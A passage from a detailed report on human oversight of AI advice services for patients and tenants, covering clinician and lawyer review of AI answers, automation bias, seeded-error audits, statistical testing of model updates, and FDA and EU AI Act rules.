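| Sign-off on every answer | 500 | 90 | Advice that is hard to undo and can wait, such as changing a prescribed dose or filing a court document |
| Review of flagged answers | 21 | About 142 | Large numbers of mostly routine questions |
| Random review after the fact | 20 | 300 | Low-risk information, and any service that needs to measure its errors |
| Hand-over on set triggers | 83 | 200 | Emergencies and cases that need an examination or a long conversation |

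Having a clinician approve every answer before it is sent would take more than three full-time clinicians and make users wait. Even with one clinician on duty day and night, which takes about 720 hours a month, a parent with a feverish baby at 2 a.m. might have to wait. The 90 harmful answers that pass review would also carry a clinician's approval, so users would have less reason to doubt them.

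In flagged review, professionals read only the answers that a judge model flags. The judge in the earlier audit example flagged 420 answers, including 225 of the 300 harmful ones (75%). Clinicians would catch about 158 of those 225 and miss about 67, and they would never see the 75 harmful answers that the judge didn't flag. Reading the other 9,580 answers as well would take 479 more hours and catch about 52 more harmful answers, or about nine hours of reading for each one.

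The service shouldn't rely on the model's own confidence to decide which answers to flag for review. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that three chatbots gave some wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. A filter that flagged only hesitant answers would have missed all of these errors.

Random review comes too late to protect most users. A sample of 400 would contain about 12 harmful answers. Clinicians would find about 8 of them, and the service could then contact the users who received those answers. Random review is mainly useful because it can reveal kinds of error that the judge never flags.

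In a hand-over, the model stops and a professional takes the case. Triggers might include chest pain or fever in a newborn for the patient service, and a court date within days for the tenant service. The table is based on the assumptions that triggers stop 500 conversations, that each takes a clinician ten minutes, that the model would have given 100 of its harmful answers in those conversations, and that the clinicians make no harmful mistakes. A symptom can't trigger a hand-over if the user doesn't mention it, and participants in the Oxford study often left symptoms out.

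Existing services mix these arrangements. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations and assigns each of the others to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. If it can't answer a question, it sends it to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

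A review may take longer than three minutes. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that AI drafts of doctors' messages often missed clinical context and could add editing work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system had drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

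### How many errors doctors catch

Professionals probably catch fewer than 70% of errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to edit 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages before sending them. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 75% of them believed the drafts were safe to use.

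The next table shows what a catch rate of 35% would mean for the patient service.

| Catch rate | Harmful answers left by full review | Harmful answers left by flagged review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 98 |
| 70% | 90 | 142 |
| 35% | 195 | 221 |

If reviewers catch 35% of the harmful answers they see, the extra 479 hours of full review would prevent about 26 more harmful answers. Full review could even do worse than flagged review, because reviewers who rarely see an error tend to become less vigilant, and only 3% of all answers are harmful, compared with more than half of flagged answers. If clinicians caught 70% of the harmful answers in flagged review but 35% in full review, flagged review would leave 142 harmful answers and full review 195. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, so reviewers might catch an even smaller share in a service where errors are rare.

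A model's wrong answer can also mislead doctors who have already reached their own conclusion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. This fell to 34.8% (8 of 23 cases) when the physician thought a source supported the model's error, compared with 92% (23 of 25) when no source seemed to support it. These samples are small, and physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

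Even 64.6% overstates the catch rate, because it leaves out physicians who did not know the answer to begin with. The published counts imply that physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 (34%) of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong. This is close to the result for patient messages, although the two tasks were very different.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate a model's output. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other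 group. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave 27 radiologists suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

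Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Simple remedies have limited effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. Telling reviewers that a draft came from an AI system may not help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

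Some results are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% isn't the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who did and did not receive a chatbot's summary of the patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. This provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

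Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers ignored much advice that experts considered safe and appropriate. A service should therefore count both the good answers its reviewers make worse and the bad ones they miss.

### Lawyers checking AI drafts

No published study appears to have measured how often practising lawyers catch errors planted in AI drafts. The evidence comes mainly from errors that reached a court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior barrister in Australia who apologised to a court after citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. In an American case, a judge found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. Demir notes that the documented cases also include judges' own orders.

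These cases show that lawyers sometimes fail to check what they file, even though it is their professional duty. We can't calculate from these cases what share of errors lawyers catch, because nobody counts the errors they correct before filing. Some of these lawyers probably never opened the decisions they cited, so a lawyer paid to review advice for a tenant might do better.

The errors hardest to notice involve real sources. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described research tools that wrote plausible text about a state's law on insanity and cited a case that did not support it. A lawyer has to read the case to catch such an error. This resembles the dermatology result, in which an apparently supportive source made physicians least likely to resist.

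Software can select drafts for lawyers to check. Liu and colleagues inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether models could find them. The best system, which used GPT-5 with access to tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the software only chooses what a lawyer checks, but all the models struggled with subtle errors.

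The tenant service will have to measure what share of errors its own lawyers catch. Until then, assuming 35% would be safer than 70%. Reviewing all 2,000 monthly answers would take 100 hours at three minutes each, and longer whenever a lawyer had to look up a local rule.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a form of sign-off in which the patient talks to the model without a doctor watching, and a physician reviews the model's advice before the patient receives it. In guardrailed AMIE, the model interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or advice about that person's care. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

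Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement in 60 scenarios with actors. A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The 20 reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than those of either human group. The reviewers sent AMIE's message, edited or not, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

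It is much less clear whether the review improved the advice. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. They considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half the cases. But reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, which was easier with the transcript beside the note. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some edits served other purposes, such as billing, and that the raters may have judged the notes by different standards.

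The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them, but it shows that a high approval rate is weak evidence of careful review. The patient service could adopt the transcript and the separation between interview and advice for questions about prescribed medicines, where an answer the next morning is often soon enough.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is good at catching errors at first may get worse. Budzyn and colleagues studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and about 22% after, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. The study was observational, so although the obvious explanation is that doctors had come to depend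 on the AI, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have contributed, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution.

A later study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% without it, but the study found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients. The results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different growths. Each Norwegian doctor did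 only about 130 procedures with the AI on average, so the study can't rule out a loss of skill after years of use.

The closest legal evidence is also reassuring. In the randomised study that Minnesota Law describes, law students who had used AI for an earlier task did better than those who hadn't when all of them then wrote a legal analysis without it. But the study covered only one sequence of tasks, and the students used AI to understand legal materials, which is different from approving drafts all day.

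Reviewers could therefore plausibly lose skill, but the evidence is inconclusive. A service can guard against this cheaply by having reviewers regularly answer some questions without the model, and their answers also provide useful labels.

### When review becomes a formality

An operator can keep a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI system that services loans, and approves some that wrongly freeze accounts. At three minutes each, 300 reviews would take 15 hours. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the information or authority to prevent it. It argues that such approvals show that the oversight has failed, and that the organisation running the system remains responsible.

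*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create a false sense of legitimacy. People's judgments of blame can also fail to reflect who had control. In an experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), reported in *Don't blame me*, an AI system left participants with six, four, two or only one possible response to a problem. Participants held the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

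This objection is right about many existing arrangements, but it applies mainly where nobody measures how well reviewers catch errors. A service can measure this with seeded errors, which are harmful answers that staff knowingly slip into the review queue. They should resemble the model's real errors, including omissions and misused sources, and past audits can supply examples. Each seeded answer belongs to an invented user, so missing one can't hurt anybody. Reviewing fifty a month would take two and a half hours. If reviewers caught 35 of the 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 35% but not to rank individual reviewers. Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers alert.

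Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. In experiments with mock criminal cases, wrong computer advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But the dermatology physicians had all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses improved whether they received the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Judging first is therefore a partial safeguard. It also takes longer, so a service might limit it to the decisions that matter most, such as whether a child needs to go to hospital tonight.

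Limiting workload would also help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts adopt wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. If the patient service limited each clinician to four hours of review a day, or 80 answers, full review would need 125 shifts a month. Flagged review would need about five, which is another reason to prefer it.

Finally, reviewers need the power to act on what they find. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override or stop them. A service could let any reviewer suspend the model's answers on a topic without asking a manager, and require suspension when reviewers confirm two similar dangerous answers within a week. If a clinician notices the old peanut advice twice, correcting only those two messages leaves other parents at risk. Suspending the topic also prevents harmful answers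 that reviewers would have missed.

### Why approvals make poor training labels

Every review produces a verdict, so a service that is short of expert labels will be tempted to train on its reviewers' approvals. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful answers, then even under full review the other 30% would be labelled "approved", and those are the answers that training most needs to correct. The approvals would still look accurate, because fewer than 1% of the 9,790 approved answers would be harmful if reviewers rejected no good ones.

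In the dermatology study, physicians gave labels before and after seeing the model's answer, so the two sets can be compared directly. These percentages are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Decisions | Physician right before seeing the model's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| The 644 in which the model was right | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| The 92 in which the model was wrong | 52.2% | 33.7% |

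The physicians' labels were better on average after they saw the model's answers, but the improvement came from questions the model already answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, seeing its answer made their labels much worse. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still train on the later labels.

Reviewers who defer to the model repeat its mistakes, so their wrong labels follow the same patterns as the model's errors. Unlike random labelling errors, these errors are unlikely to cancel out in training.

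Suppose the model always gives parents the old peanut advice, and clinicians catch and correct it a third of the time. If the developer trains only on approved answers, every example on this topic will contain the old advice. If the developer also trains on the corrections, a third of the examples will contain the current advice, though the other two-thirds will still contain the old advice. Corrections are therefore more useful than approvals, but the AMIE experiment suggests that a second expert should check them.

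The better source of labels is a professional who has not seen the model's answer. In cases the patient service has set aside for training, clinicians can write down the right action before they see that answer, and the service can store their judgement separately from the final decision. Approvals can still help run the service, for example by showing which topics take reviewers the longest. But the approval rate may rise either because the model has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading carefully, and the service can find out which only by seeding errors or having experts do a fresh audit.

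## Controlling updates to a model that keeps learning

A service can keep using audits and reviewers' corrections to improve its model. To avoid exposing users to untested versions, the service can train one copy of the model while users talk to another, frozen copy. The trained copy replaces the frozen one only after passing a fixed series of checks.

### Steps, signatures and the log

The table proposes such a series for the patient service. In the tenant service, lawyers would sign in place of clinicians.

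| Step | What happens | Who signs | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Engineers fix the weights, instructions, guideline documents and filters as one numbered version | Engineering lead | A digital fingerprint of each part |
| Record the training | Engineers list the training questions, the source of each label and the reward | Data manager | A check that the data include no sealed or audited conversation and respect client confidentiality |
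| Retest | A tester from outside the training team runs the probe sets and the sealed test set | Tester and clinical lead | Pass marks, dated before the test, and all results |
| Shadow running | The new version answers real questions, but users see only the old version's answers | Clinical lead | Clinicians' grades for both versions |
| Small release | One user in ten gets the new version | Clinical lead and head of the service | The version that wrote each answer |
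| Watch | Clinicians audit the new version's answers | Clinical lead | A running count of harmful answers, and complaints |
| Full release or rollback | The new version goes to everyone, or the old one returns | Clinical lead and head of the service for release, any clinician on duty for rollback | The time, the reason and the users to contact |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can confirm that the version in service is the one that passed.

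A release needs two signatures but a rollback needs only one, because a late rollback could lead to a death, while an unnecessary one loses only some weeks of improvement. A rollback can still go wrong. Suppose the service corrects its peanut guideline in March and releases new weights the same month, then finds that the updated model misses emergencies. It now needs February's weights with March's guideline, and nobody has tested them together. The service should therefore retest its fallback version whenever a document changes.

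A sealed test set becomes less reliable as more versions are tested on it. If an inadequate version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is about 41%. The tester should log every attempt, tell the developers only whether each version passed, and keep adding new cases.

An auditor could start by picking ten of the past year's answers at random. For each one, the log should show which version of the model produced it, what that version was trained on, how it scored on each test and who approved it. Engineers should be able to load that version and get roughly the same test results. The log should also include versions that failed. If a service has never rejected a version, its tests are probably too easy. Other warning signs are pass marks that someone changed after seeing the results and approvals given within minutes of receiving a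 long report.

### Detecting a worse version

Suppose the old version's harmful-error rate is 3% and the new version's is 5%. For the patient service, that means 200 more harmful answers a month. Clinicians grade *n* answers from each version, and a standard test compares the rates they find, *p*₁ for the old version and *p*₂ for the new:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the average of the two rates. The test raises an alarm if *z* is above 1.645, which would happen 5% of the time if the versions were equally safe. With 400 answers from each version, the typical result is 12 harmful answers from the old version and 20 from the new. That gives a *z* of 1.44, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the old version gave 12 harmful answers, the new one would have to give at least 22 to raise one.

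Overall, the test detects this rise only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,200 answers per version, or six months of the patient service's entire budget for expert labels.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if clinicians found exactly 12 harmful answers in each set of 400, the new version's true rate of harmful answers could be up to 2 percentage points higher than the old version's. A small rise, from 3% to 3.5%, would set off the alarm only about 11% of the time, yet four such increases in a row would bring the rate to 5%. So developers should compare each new version with the original release as well as with its immediate predecessor.

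Giving both versions the same questions helps because some questions are hard for any version. The test can ignore questions that both answer harmfully, since these don't show which version is worse, and count only those that only one answers harmfully. The table keeps the rates at 3% and 5% and varies how often the two versions fail on the same question.

| Questions on which both versions give harmful answers | Chance of detection with 400 questions | Questions needed for 80% detection |
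|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 42% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 50% | 930 |
| 2% | 64% | 620 |
| 2.5% | 75% | 460 |

These figures are approximate, and an exact test would detect somewhat less. At an overlap of 2%, testing both versions on the same 200 questions works about as well as testing each on 400 separate questions, with half the grading. The overlap is probably larger after light retraining than after a change of base model. Shadow running supplies shared questions automatically, but only for the next reply, because once the old version has asked the parent something, the rest of the conversation depends on that question.

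The service can also reuse grades from old audits. If it already has 1,200 graded answers from the old version, grading 400 from the new one detects the rise about 58% of the time. More old data could not bring this above about 71%, because the estimate for the new version would still rest on only 400 answers. The comparison is fair only if the clinicians' standards and the mix of questions have stayed the same. A flu season, for example, could change the mix.

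After a small release, the service can add up evidence as it arrives. Repeating the ordinary test every month would cause too many false alarms, because each repetition adds another chance of one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this by keeping a running score. If long experience shows that 3% of the old version's answers were harmful, and the service wants to detect a rise to 5%, each harmful answer from the new version adds ln(0.05/0.03), or 0.51, and each harmless one subtracts 0.021. The service rolls back the update if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the score falls to −1.56. These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a rise to 5%.

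If the true rate is 5%, the test needs roughly 350 answers on average, compared with about 540 for a test of fixed size. At 170 audited answers a month, reaching 350 takes about two months. A very bad version fails much sooner, since six harmful answers among the first 15 are enough to fail it.

How quickly clinicians detect a problem depends on how many answers they grade, not on how many people use the new version. Over two months, a full release would cause about 400 extra harmful answers. A release to one user in ten would cause about 40, and clinicians would detect the problem just as quickly if they took the whole audit sample from those users. If clinicians confirm a new and potentially fatal error, the service should roll back the update the same day, without waiting for statistical evidence.

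### A person in each training round

Some developers let an AI agent run most of the training and have a person approve each round. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Actava AI used this approach to adapt Kimi-K2.6, a general model with a trillion weights, for medicine. The agent starts each round by planning what to improve and which data and measures to use, and a person approves the plan. The agent then trains a candidate, runs medical benchmarks on it, sorts the failures by cause and writes new training examples to address them. A person inspects the candidate and the new data, then decides whether to keep the candidate, revert to the previous one, refine the data further or deploy.

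The loop still relies on expert labels, because physician-written criteria and exam answer keys determine many of the benchmark scores. The table shows percentage scores by round for two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and starting score | Round | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, 50.3 | 1 | 60.1 | Revert |
| | 2 | 63.4 | Keep |
| MedXpertQA, 56.9 | 1 | 54.1 | Revert |
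| | 2 | 54.5 | Revert |
| | 3 | 60.3 | Keep |
| | 4 | 63.6 | Keep |
| | 5 | 44.0 | Revert |

A program that looked only at total scores would have made the same decision as the reviewer in every MedXpertQA round. In the first HealthBench round, however, the reviewer rejected the candidate even though its total score had risen by almost 10 points, because its score on a subset of questions had fallen by 25 points. For example, the candidate gave an incomplete billing code for sciatica, which the original model had given correctly. If the subset consists of questions chosen because their scores fell, some of that drop is inevitable. Even so, an advice service needs its reviewers to look for new errors even when the average improves.

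The evidence that human approval makes the loop safer is weak. Chen and colleagues did not run the loop without reviewers for comparison, and they do not identify the reviewers or report whether any were clinicians. They also used the same medical benchmarks to choose candidates and to report the final results, which probably overstates the improvement. Results on mathematics, science and customer-service tasks, which did not guide those choices, suggest that the model kept its general abilities. Chen and colleagues warn that strong scores do not show that the model is safe for unsupervised clinical use.

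The developers trained the released model on the combined data from all the successful rounds, rather than releasing one of the candidates that reviewers had kept. It scored 94.0% on a test of work with electronic health records, compared with 97.3% for the last candidate approved for that task. The final model therefore needs its own test, even when reviewers have approved the candidates from earlier rounds.

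### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

If the patient service counts as a medical device in the United States, its developer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise specified changes in advance, under a law from December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

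- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will make them.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and update the devices.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

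The FDA's 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* keeps these parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA authorises it. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can seize the device.

A plan can allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on new data from the same kinds of patient or improve its performance for a subgroup, but not to change what the device is for. In one of the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions would need a new submission before it could advise patients directly. If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. The protocol should also compare each version with both the original and the most recent one, which helps prevent a slow decline in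 performance.

Several questions in the 2024 guidance apply to self-generated labels, though the guidance does not mention such labels. It defines the reference standard as the best available evidence of a patient's true condition. Its questions include whether any method for determining that standard is automated, whether training and testing use different standards, and whether errors in the standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them. With majority-vote labels, the errors coincide by design because the device produces the labels.

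A plan could therefore probably cover training on self-generated labels, but only if clinicians' labels decided whether each version passed. The patient service might propose two retrainings a year, using majority votes on triage decisions for the same topics and age groups, with a sealed test set and limits on every probe set. A plan to retrain on whatever users ask would be too vague. The manufacturer would also have to specify from the start which kind of labels it will use. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. A developer who switched from clinicians' labels to majority votes halfway through would probably need one too.

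The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those changes. But the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) states that, as of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any AI device, generative or otherwise, whose model keeps learning in service. After August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, so it cannot have authorised a language model that learns in service by then either. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still planning its policy on generative devices in November.

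### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. A provider must assess such a system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A planned retraining between releases should not require a new assessment either, since the definition covers only unplanned changes. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about how to test such changes.

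Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a system keeps learning, its developers must design it to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and they must address any loops that remain. Majority-vote training on live questions is a direct example, because the model's answer becomes its next training label.

Other feedback loops pass through users. If the patient service wrongly reassures parents about a symptom, they may stop asking about it, and the next set of training questions will include fewer that could reveal the error. Probe sets help because their questions don't depend on what users ask. Labels from clinicians who haven't seen the model's answer also help, as does keeping the model's own text out of the training data. The legal duties apply only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed many of them.

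### When the supplier changes the model

A service that rents access to a supplier's model may have no control over its updates. The supplier can change the weights, safety filters or hidden instructions while keeping the model's name. The service's log would then show the same version even though the advice had changed. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but that a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change.

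The service is still responsible for the result. The FDA warns that changes to an underlying model, over which a manufacturer may have little control, could bias a device or affect its intended use. Under the agency's older guidance, a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software gives up control of that software but remains responsible for the device's safety. An August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of confidential FDA files on underlying models, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves.

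A contract can reduce the risk. The service should ask for a fixed, dated version, several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, and access to both the old and new versions during the change. A few weeks' notice would be too short to run the comparisons above.

The service also needs a way to detect changes that the supplier doesn't announce. A program can ask the model 1,000 short probe questions every night and score the answers. If the model normally gets 95% right, an alarm set to go off below 92.8% would be triggered by chance less than once in a thousand nights, but would almost certainly catch a fall to 90% on the first night. The program can also track the length of live answers and the share that refer people to a professional, since a sudden shift in either may reveal a change that the probe questions miss.

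The judge model that selects answers for human review needs the same nightly check. In the earlier example, it flagged 75% of harmful answers. If a supplier's update reduced this to 50%, another 75 harmful answers a month would go unreviewed, even though the advice model had not changed.

When an alarm goes off, the service should treat the altered model as a new version and start again at the first step. It can't roll back if the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, so it needs a tested alternative from another supplier or on its own computers. Running a model with downloadable weights removes the risk of silent changes, but the service then has to maintain the model itself.

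## Rules for medical advice

Most of the tests and update rules proposed for the patient service are voluntary unless the law treats the service as a medical device. In the United States, the European Union and the UK, whether it counts as one depends mainly on what the developer intends it to do. None of the three appears to have a rule specific to label-free training, but existing rules limit which patient data a developer can train on and who can judge the result.

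### When US law treats software as a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA judges that intention largely from how the maker describes and markets the product. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) discuss the four conditions that such software must meet:

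1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

The patient service fails the third condition because it advises patients. FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. The service might be exempt if it gave the same advice to a nurse and showed the guideline behind that advice.

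The January guidance also relaxed the rules for software used by health professionals. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". Urgent predictions still count as device functions. In an example from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event can't.

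The fourth condition is a weak safeguard for language models because a cited guideline can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the dermatology study suggests.

Under an older policy, the FDA does not enforce device requirements against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. The patient service goes further, for instance by telling a parent whether a particular child can have ibuprofen now, so it would probably need authorisation. Its developer should ask the FDA before building the product around an exemption.

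General chatbots such as ChatGPT are currently outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive. Their makers offer them as general assistants and typically tell users not to rely on them for diagnosis. A company that answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people may therefore need no authorisation, even though a small service built carefully for that purpose does. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. But almost any general model can answer a medical question, so a rule based on what a model can do would cover nearly all of them.

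There is little precedent for a service like this one. The government says the FDA has authorised no generative AI device, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the December 2025 clearance of a language-model function from UpDoc. The two may be counting differently, because Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface to a fixed medical protocol. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets selected companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

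### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The discussion paper is still useful to developers as the most detailed account of the evidence the FDA might one day want.

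It rates the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it gives information without directing the user, then it directs the user to act, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The table rates the patient service's possible tasks on both. The cream, chest pain and insulin rows use the FDA's own examples, as Innolitics reports them, and the other ratings are estimates.

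| Task | How independently the software acts | Consequences of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what paracetamol does | Gives information | Limited |
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs the user | Limited |
| Telling a parent whether a child can have ibuprofen now | Directs the user | Moderate, or severe if the child has kidney disease |
| Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Directs the user | Severe |
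| Telling a patient how to adjust background insulin | Directs the user | Severe |
| Renewing a prescription with no clinician involved | Acts alone | Depends on the medicine |

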